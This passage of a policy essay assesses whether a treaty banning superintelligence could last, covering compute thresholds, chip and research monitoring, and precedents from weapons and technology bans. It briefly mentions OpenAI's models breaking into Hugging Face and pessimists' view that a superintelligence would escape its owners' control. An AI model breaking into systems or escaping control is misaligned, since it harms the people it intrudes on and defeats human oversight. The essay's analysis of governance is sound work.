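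The price of computing may matter as well as its scale. In a discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argued that most of the clever innovations of the past would not have happened if computing had never become cheaper, because researchers find them by trial and error and could not have afforded the trials. If so, halting progress in chips would slow algorithmic progress too. The discussion also included a concession that hardware restrictions will not be enough if people wait long enough. Researchers with a fixed budget of computation would still learn something each year, and they could choose their experiments more carefully.

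Even if chip research halted, prices could still fall somewhat, because manufacturers could make existing designs more cheaply once they had paid for their factories. Halting production would limit computing more, since AI chips typically last only a few years and the world's stock would shrink as they wore out.

The greatest uncertainty is whether the AI systems that a ban permits could do the research themselves. If doubling all the research ever done would more than double efficiency, automated researchers could improve AI faster and faster, since each improvement would make them better at finding the next. Some estimates of this return on research are above that threshold and others are below it. Epoch AI considers runaway progress less likely than not, because improvements may help only in ever larger training runs, but it still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year at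 about 15% once AI research is automated. That gain would be ten times what is needed to close the 10,000-fold gap.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues want development to stop before AI can automate much of the research. If such systems already exist, a ban has to control how people use them as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not clearly have this ability. By September 2026, the legislators Sanders and Casar were arguing that models could already automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, a ban that started now and left current models in use would weaken faster than the historical rates suggest.

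### Does the brain show that 10^24 FLOP is enough?

The human brain is a rough guide to how much computation intelligence needs. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's first 30 years of thought would take about 10^24 FLOP, which is the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

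Other estimates of the brain's computing speed give very different totals. Carlsmith considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, which would put 30 years of thought between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) estimates 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second and notes that 30 years at the higher figure comes to about 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

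If these figures are even roughly right, general intelligence is possible with less than 10^24 FLOP. The threshold would then work only because nobody yet knows how to use that much computation as well as the brain does. Scher and colleagues similarly conclude that much more efficient methods probably exist, because people learn from far fewer examples than current AI models do.

However, the comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the human brain. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating evolution's search by computer might take around 10^41 FLOP. Engineers would not have to repeat all of it, but they would have to discover what evolution built into a newborn's brain. The comparison also leaves out the help a child gets from a body, teachers and an inherited culture. And a 30-year-old human is not a superintelligence, so 10^24 FLOP might be enough to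 produce a capable mind but not one that outperforms everyone.

The brain also suggests that hardware has room to improve, since it runs on about 20 watts. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, close to Carlsmith's figure for the brain, but draws about 700 watts. The physical limit is much further away. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, more than 200 million times as much, though a single operation erases many bits.

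Ordinary silicon chips will reach practical limits much sooner. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the chips' energy efficiency could improve about 200-fold before reaching its limit. At the rate prices have fallen, that would take about 19 years. At an H100's best efficiency, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 200,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as an average American home uses in 18 or 19 years. After a 200-fold improvement, it would use about as much as the home does in a month. The limit on silicon would therefore stop one of the trends that weaken a ban, but only after a run of this size had become cheap.

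### Lower thresholds, fewer chips and less research

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limit would start at 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 for further training of models that predate the agreement. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and could use only methods on an official list. Smaller runs would need no approval. Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 in about a week, so Scher and colleagues expect few hobbyists to cross that line by accident.

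A technical body would test models trained in the monitored range to see how capable a given amount of computation can now make them. If waiting would endanger security, its director-general could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Each council member would have a veto, and the only members at first would be the United States and China. Either government could therefore block a lower threshold while algorithms continued to improve. The drafters could instead let a reduction stand unless both governments rejected it, but then an overcautious director-general could restrict harmless work with few checks.

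Lowering the threshold would soon restrict scientific research. If efficiency improves by 3x a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in about four years. Roughly a year later, it would drop below the computation that Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 2, so biologists would need an exemption to train a similar model. After ten years, a single H100 could complete a forbidden run overnight. Each tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about two years of improvement at this rate, compared with 24 years if efficiency improved by 1.1x a year.

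Controlling chips would prevent large training runs even if algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, and companies could keep running existing models. The council could also limit how many AI chips manufacturers produce each year. If nobody could track new chips, production would stop, and society would lose whatever useful work those chips could have done.

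Few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, so this limit would barely affect ordinary computer users today. But if prices kept halving every two and a half years, the same computing power would cost about $2,000 in 20 years, and the limit would cover a good home computer. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might be impossible. To prevent this, their draft would restrict research into more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and phone chips, so this restriction could also slow improvements in ordinary electronics. Data centres would also use more electricity than they would with better chips.

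Restricting research into algorithms would slow the ban's erosion most directly, and the table of closing times shows how much difference this could make. The draft would restrict research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could study controlled topics under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities.

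Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the threshold a little every year would be too late for a jump like that. A successful approach outside current machine learning might need so little computation that it would fall below any practical threshold.

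If computing kept getting cheaper, governments would have to restrict and monitor many more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while several million to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most of those people cannot afford the important experiments today, but many more could as prices fell.

It is also unclear whether the US government can legally restrict such research. Under a 1946 law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop it publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. Restrictions on AI research would affect much more ordinary science, because a method that reduces the computing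 needed to train a chatbot may do the same for a model of proteins or the weather.

An exemption for applied research might also let through the discoveries that matter most. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so officials could easily have classified the work as applied research. To catch a discovery like that, they would have to review applied work too and recognise its wider uses before publication.

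## How long have past bans and taboos on technologies lasted?

A ban on superintelligence would have to last for decades while computing got cheaper. Its supporters often point out that people have given up other technologies. Aguirre lists human cloning, heritable genetic engineering and advanced biological weapons. Hunt cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of nations have ratified, and a nuclear treaty from the 1980s. Some of these examples are weaker than they look. The main nuclear disarmament treaty of the 1980s, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons for about two decades after signing a treaty against them.

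Some prohibitions exist mainly as law. Others have become taboos, shared norms that make using or building a technology widely unthinkable. Taboos restrain people more than law and deterrence alone do, and can restrain people whom no law binds, but governments can't create a taboo just by signing a treaty.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, according to Chatham House's *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (2025). The taboo took years to form. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* reports that President Truman, who had ordered the attacks, said privately in 1948 that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women and children. Yet his successor, Eisenhower, authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in urgent situations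 if they could not reach him, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* recounts.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that revulsion at nuclear weapons grew until options that some American officials had once found plausible, such as using small nuclear weapons on the battlefield in a limited war, became practically unthinkable. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, but it explains less in Korea and Vietnam, where the United States fought opponents that had no nuclear weapons of their own. The public may not share the taboo, however. In surveys summarised in the encyclopaedia article *Nuclear taboo*, most people in the countries studied supported using nuclear weapons when that was the most effective option, though fewer did when many civilians would die.

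Nuclear weapons haven't been used in war for 81 years, but this is weaker evidence that the taboo will last for centuries than it seems. If the chance of use had been 3.6% every year, the world would still have had about a 5% chance of getting this far without a nuclear attack, since (1 − 0.036)^81 ≈ 0.05. The record alone therefore can't firmly rule out a risk that high, and at that rate the taboo would have less than a 3% chance of lasting another century. At 0.5% a year, it would have about a 61% chance.

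Efforts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons have been less successful. Five states had tested them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and Kristensen and Korda count nine nuclear-armed states in *World nuclear forces* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, nine is fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and law, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa dismantled a finished arsenal around 1990.

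The limits on existing nuclear arsenals are getting weaker. New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, ended in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda estimate that militaries held about 9,745 warheads for potential use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The German broadcaster DW reports that more governments again rely on nuclear weapons for their defence, and that policy has changed drastically in countries such as Finland and Sweden, which once supported nuclear disarmament.

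Advocates of a superintelligence ban want to stop anyone from building one, so the comparable nuclear prohibition is the one on acquiring the bomb, rather than the taboo on using it. The prohibition on acquiring the bomb slowed its spread, but nine states now have it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them.

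The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, which both deny. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, so the norm against them has lasted for half a century, even though one of the convention's most powerful parties ignored it.

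The prohibition on chemical weapons dates from 1899, when governments at the Hague promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. No army had a usable gas shell yet. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which let it claim it had not broken the promise. Both sides then used gas until the war ended. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let states keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, banned possession too, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

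The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the early bans on gas mattered because they put it in a separate category, so that using it always needed a special justification. He argued that its cruelty does not explain the prohibition, since armies accept other weapons that kill just as horribly. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield, though fear of retaliation also played a part.

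States have repeatedly broken the prohibition on using chemical weapons when their victims could not retaliate with the same weapons. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq killed thousands of people with it in the 1980s, including its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine many times. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors began working with the new government to find what he had hidden.

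Price thinks the taboo still holds because violators deny what they did instead of defending it. That is a fair test of a norm, and it shows that a taboo can survive violations. But a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every violation if pessimists are right that the first one could be fatal.

### Landmines

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, and by mid-2025 more than 160 states had joined. Members destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

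In the summer of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and by February 2026 all five had left. They cited the threat from Russia, which has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine is also a member, but under the treaty a state cannot complete its withdrawal while it is at war. Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that.

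The five countries withdrew legally. The treaty requires only six months' notice and, as Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties*, "a full explanation" of the reasons. All five border Russia and had joined when a large land war in Europe seemed unlikely. They left once they thought they might have to fight a country that had kept the weapon. Members of a superintelligence treaty would face the same pressure if a major AI power stayed outside it.

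### Cloning and gene editing

Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 276 failed attempts. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature the next year, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Dozens of countries now forbid reproductive cloning. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence, and nobody has since shown that they have cloned a human.

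The taboo on human cloning appears to have been completely successful, but it hasn't been tested much because few people wanted the technology. Infertile couples could already use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and the risks to mother and child would deter most doctors. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they got two healthy animals from 79 implanted embryos.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, is a stronger test. A Council of Europe convention banned it in 1997, long before anyone could do it well. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly allowed it. By then the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had already announced, in November 2018, that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child followed.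 A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Other scientists responded by calling for a stronger prohibition. In 2019 a group that included two pioneers of the editing method asked countries to agree to a moratorium of perhaps five years, and in May 2025 three organisations in gene and cell therapy called for one of ten years. Nobody is publicly known to have repeated He's experiment, so the taboo has lasted so far among individual scientists, but companies may soon challenge it. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

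### Antarctic mining and Japan's guns

In 1988, governments negotiated a convention to regulate mining in Antarctica, but Australia and France refused to ratify it and pressed for a ban instead. The Madrid Protocol, signed in 1991 and in force since 1998, forbids all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. Until 2048, lifting it requires the agreement of every state with a vote in the Antarctic Treaty system. After that, any of those states can call a conference to review the protocol, but changing the ban would still require, among other conditions, ratification by all 26 states that had a vote in 1991. If the conference adopted a change and it failed to take effect within three years, however, a state that wanted to mine could eventually leave the protocol.

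Nobody is known to have mined in Antarctica. Russian ships have surveyed the seabed for oil and gas, and critics reject Russia's claim that this is science, calling it prospecting. The mining ban has cost the countries that agreed to it very little so far, because minerals are far cheaper to extract elsewhere.

Japan's supposed renunciation of guns would be the longest case by far. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies used them in huge numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan then deliberately returned to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa rulers concentrated gun-making in places they controlled and bought fewer and fewer guns, until American warships arrived in 1853. *Paths Untaken* lists this as a 250-year firearms ban.

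Historians of Japan dispute Perrin's account of the country giving up guns. The Tokugawa had won the civil wars and faced no serious foreign enemy, so they had little reason to buy or improve weapons. They also never abolished guns. The historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept large numbers of them, with official permission, to protect their crops from wild boar and other animals. Perrin's example is closer to gun control during a long peace than to a nation giving up a technology it needed.

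### How does superintelligence compare?

The table roughly rates each prohibition on six features that could affect how long it lasts. A ban should be easiest to keep when the technology has little military or commercial value, violations are easy to see, the inputs are scarce, good substitutes exist and people have already seen the harm. The years show when each prohibition began or its treaty opened for signature.

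| Prohibition | Military value | Commercial value | Visibility of violations | Scarcity of inputs | Substitutes | Harm seen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons (1945) | High | None | High | High | Some | Yes |
| Acquiring nuclear weapons (1968) | High | None | Medium | High | Some | Yes |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Low to medium | None | Low | Low | Good | Some |
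| Using chemical weapons (1925) | Medium | None | Medium | Low | Good | Yes |
| Landmines (1997) | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Some | Yes |
| Human cloning (1998) | None | Low | Low | Medium | Good | In animals |
| Heritable gene editing (1997) | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Good | No |
| Guns in Japan (1607, disputed) | Low in peacetime | Low | Medium | Medium | Good in peacetime | Yes |
| Antarctic mining (1991) | None | Low at present | High | High | Good | Oil spills only |
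| Superintelligence | Very high, if controllable | Very high | Low to medium | High now, but falling | Partial | No |

Superintelligence is the only entry with both high military and high commercial value, so none of the past bans had to restrain armies and companies that both badly wanted the same thing. The bans with the fewest violations, on human cloning and Antarctic mining, cover things that hardly anyone has had a strong reason to do.

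A ban on superintelligence would have one clear advantage: inspectors can look for the scarce chips that large training runs need, much as they look for enriched uranium. Narrow AI could also replace superintelligence for some purposes, such as designing drugs, but it could not give a government a general lead over its rivals.

The rating for military value depends on whether governments believe they could control a superintelligence. Those that do would consider it the most valuable weapon ever built. If they instead accept the pessimists' view that a superintelligence would escape control and kill its owners too, they would see no military value in it, and a ban might resemble Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, which he could give up because he did not expect to need them. Persuading governments of the danger would therefore do more to keep a ban in force than the precedents would.

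### How often do states leave treaties?

Political scientists and lawyers have also counted how often states leave treaties, because individual cases can mislead. Helfer found that states ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times between 1945 and 2004 and left them 1,547 times. At least one state had left 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt defines exit more narrowly and counts 572 exits against 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010.

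Older treaties are more likely to have lost a member. Helfer found that 37 of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, or 14%, had lost at least one member by 2004. If that rate stayed constant, about 41% of treaties would lose a member within 200 years. Most would survive the loss, but a superintelligence treaty might not if the United States or China left.

These averages probably make a superintelligence treaty look more durable than it would be, because they include many agreements that governments have little reason to leave. Helfer notes that some exits are trivial too, such as when a state leaves an old treaty because it has joined a revised one. Arms control treaties impose heavier obligations on their members, and many let a state decide for itself whether "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests and, if so, leave.

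Precise rules in a superintelligence treaty might also make states more likely to leave it. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation that used machine learning to classify many treaties, finds that states are significantly more likely to leave treaties that are precise or that delegate authority to another body. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does both, with its exact compute thresholds and its technical body. States may stay in vague treaties partly because those treaties require so little of them.

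A state that leaves a treaty loses some cooperation from the remaining members. Schmidt finds that they ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state over the following seven years, and that the effect is larger when the exit attracts attention or seriously harms them. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive lead over its rivals would accept much worse consequences than these.

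Treaty-makers seldom aim for permanence. Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) and found that the typical agreement has a fixed term. Over 80% of economic agreements do, as do just over half of environmental ones. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she explains that states prefer fixed terms when they can't predict how an agreement will turn out. Coffee exporters could accept their quotas in 1962 because they knew they could renegotiate them later. Brazil's share then fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983, and cooperation continued.

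Koremenos concludes that an agreement's long duration does not show a deep commitment, and that a series of short agreements can produce lasting cooperation. Few subjects are harder to predict than superintelligence, so her theory suggests that states would want a fixed term for a treaty on it. But while coffee exporters could try again the next year if negotiations failed, somebody might build a superintelligence if the treaty lapsed for a year.

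### Which cases do people remember?

Anyone who studies only the Antarctic and nuclear cases will overestimate how often prohibitions last, because many others failed. In 1139 a church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, but armies went on using them. In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships until the crews were safe, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to attack Japanese shipping without warning.

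Secret violations add to this bias. In 1985 a researcher could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a ten-year success, because violations were suspected but not proven. Some bans that appear successful today may also have undiscovered violations.

Maas argues that people also overlook cases of restraint, because failures of arms control are better known than weapons that nobody built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says many still need much more analysis.

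People drop technologies for many reasons. *Paths Untaken* attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but early batteries also gave the cars a short range. When people drop a technology because it works badly, we learn little about whether they can resist one that works well. Maas also points out that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products.

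The research group AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by looking only for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three such cases: nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet).

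Social norms and regulation held back some technologies despite their large potential benefits. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering, for example, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Technologies that were used less also improved more slowly. American nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper around 1970, partly because companies built too few to learn from.

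Korzekwa's main doubt is whether developers could have captured much of the value of these technologies. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no company could have charged for most of that benefit. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture, and companies already invest in it on that basis. His cases therefore show that norms can block a technology that is very valuable to society, but they are weaker evidence that norms can block one that is very valuable to its developers.

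### Can a taboo form before a disaster?

The world had seen what nuclear weapons and poison gas do to people before the taboos against them became strong. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and opponents of infecting volunteers still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American doctors left Black men untreated for decades. He is unsure how much such events cause opposition and how much they only give opponents a good example. People who want to ban superintelligence have no comparable event to cite. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which alarmed people but killed nobody.

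Governments have sometimes banned a use of a technology before it began. A 1967 treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and no state is known to have done so. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which no army had yet adopted for battle. Bans on human cloning, heritable gene editing and Antarctic mining also came before anyone had done any of them.

In most of these cases, governments gave up little. Nuclear weapons in orbit offer little advantage over missiles that can reach their targets in half an hour, and the laser protocol still lets armies dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily. The Hague promise of 1899 is the clearest example of an early ban on a weapon armies turned out to want, and it failed in the first major war between the states that had made it. It may still have helped later, if Price is right that it marked gas as a special case.

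Scientists can also form a taboo among themselves. For years the small community of climate researchers disapproved of studying geoengineering and avoided doing so, although geoengineering had caused no disaster. The taboo largely collapsed after the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article in 2006 that took the idea seriously. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years. Korzekwa doubts that a similar taboo would work for AI, because so many researchers have already built careers in the field.

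A taboo on superintelligence could form before a disaster, but there is no past case of a technology taboo forming that early and then lasting despite strong military and commercial demand.

### The closest precedent

The ban on biological weapons is the closest precedent for a ban on superintelligence. It forbids development as well as use, and it covers a small part of a field that also produces medicines and vaccines. A violator can hide the work in an ordinary-looking laboratory. A contagious weapon could also spread back to the country that released it, which gives even a selfish government some reason to renounce it. Pessimists hope that governments will come to see superintelligence, too, as a danger to the country that builds it.

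The biological weapons ban is good evidence that nearly every government might sign a ban on superintelligence and that the norm could last at least 50 years, but it is poor evidence that everyone would comply. A secret AI programme would be harder to hide today than the Soviet biological weapons programme was, because it would need large data centres and a lot of electricity, but hiding it would become easier as computing got cheaper. A ban on superintelligence would also face business pressure that the biological weapons ban never did, because no company expected to earn trillions of dollars from biological weapons.

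Cheating on a superintelligence ban could also do more harm than cheating on the bioweapons ban did. The Soviet Union made anthrax by the tonne and kept it in storage, and the known deaths came from an accident in one city. Other governments had time to discover the programme and press Russia to end it. If pessimists are right about superintelligence, nobody could store one safely, and if one government broke the ban, others might have no time to respond.

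## What would keep a ban in force for generations?

The Soviet Union could cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention for so long partly because the treaty had no inspectors. Scher and colleagues try to avoid that weakness in their draft agreement, which sets out in detail how governments would check on one another. The agreement has no end date, but they don't intend it to be permanent. A permanent ban would need checks at least as good, and they would have to keep working for much longer.

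### How the draft agreement would work

Within 120 days, each government would have to locate every cluster above the limit of 16 H100 chips and move it to a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. Large data centres could stay where they are. Each government would also file a register of the chips' location, type and number and how they are connected, and update it at least every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

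Officials would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians and sting operations to find undeclared chips. The sales records have large gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, which is feasible because very few companies make the essential parts and machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. The draft restricts sales of factory equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a country could join, build up its own factories and then leave.

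Inspectors at the declared facilities would check how owners used their chips. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training a model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

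The research bans are harder to check, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large building. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to do the forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how governments could verify such bans but leaves open which research they should cover. Governments would have to settle that before an auditor could tell whether anyone had broken the rules.

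The United States and China would also each run their own intelligence operations, and all members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or other remote surveillance. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approved, the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

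A government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including against countries that had never joined. These actions include seizing chips, bombing data centres and sabotage by hacking. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

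A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, under the "extraordinary events" clause common in arms control treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, it would face the same Protective Actions as anyone else.

This system would restrain small countries much more effectively than the two that run it. Either the United States or China could use its council veto to block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. Each would have to rely on its own spies to catch the other cheating and its own threats to stop it. The two governments could also amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, so if both wanted superintelligence, they could legally end the ban in a day.

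### Ten years or a hundred

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors controlled all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Most chips that escaped the search would wear out within a decade or so, though an owner could make them last longer by using them sparingly and keeping spares.

Other parts depend on conditions that will probably last ten years but perhaps not a hundred. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and the United States and China lead in AI. But China is already developing its own chip supply chain, and by 2126 the leading AI power could be a country with no seat on the council. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, or will be able to for some years. If smaller, simpler factories could one day make good enough chips, inspectors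 would have to find those too.

A permanent ban would require monitoring factories, inspecting data centres and restricting research indefinitely. Restricting research might get easier over time, because the people who know how to train frontier models would retire and few students would prepare for a career that no longer existed. But inspectors can't recognise a forbidden method unless they understand it, so the coalition would have to keep teaching some people the knowledge it wanted everyone else to lose, and any of them might leave with it.

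### What could end it

A war between the United States and China would probably end the agreement quickly, since neither would let the other's inspectors into its data centres and each would look for any weapon that might help it win. Taiwan adds to the danger because it is both the most likely cause of such a war and the source of most of the chips the agreement tracks.

A change of government could end the ban without a war. A century includes 25 American presidential terms, and presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without a vote in Congress. A revolution or a power struggle in China could bring in leaders who never accepted the ban.

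If a small country withdrew, the others could cut off its chips and threaten to bomb its data centres. Such threats would be far less believable against the United States or China, which could answer with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. Another option is to make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. With either device, a country that withdrew could lose the use of its existing chips, but if it had its own factories it could eventually make chips without them.

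A secret programme could defeat the ban while the treaty stayed in force and every government publicly supported it, much as the Soviet programme did. Even a false suspicion could be dangerous, because a government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence might attack that rival or start its own programme.

People might also forget why the ban exists. If it worked, nobody would see the disaster it was meant to prevent, and by 2080 most officials would know about the danger only from old books and reports. Each generation would have to persuade the next to keep paying for inspectors and doing without the technology.

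### The chance of lasting 50 or 100 years

These dangers add up even if each one is small. If h is the chance that the ban collapses in any given year, and h never changes, the chance that it still stands after t years is

S = (1 − h)^t.

In the last two rows of the table, the yearly risk changes over time. All the rates are illustrative, because nobody can measure the real rate.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Still standing after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
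|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| Starts at 0.2% and doubles every 20 years | 77% | 17% | Almost 0% |
| Starts at 2% and halves every 20 years | 61% | 56% | 55% |

Five independent dangers that each strike once in 250 years on average are enough to create a yearly risk of about 2%, so no single danger has to be likely. The treaties of the late 1940s that Helfer studied lost their first member at a rate of roughly 0.26% a year, close to the lowest rate in the table. Most of those treaties required much less of their members than a ban on superintelligence would.

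If a ban has the same chance of failing every year, however small, it will eventually collapse, even if it was written to be permanent. With a 1% chance each year, the ban has about a 10% chance of failing within ten years, a 50% chance of failing within 69, and about a 10% chance of lasting more than 229. A "permanent" ban may therefore be a long delay whose length nobody can predict.

A long delay might be enough for many pessimists. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that 80 years without superintelligence "might well be enough". A ban would have an 85% chance of lasting that long if its yearly risk of collapse were 0.2%, but only 45% at 1% and 20% at 2%.

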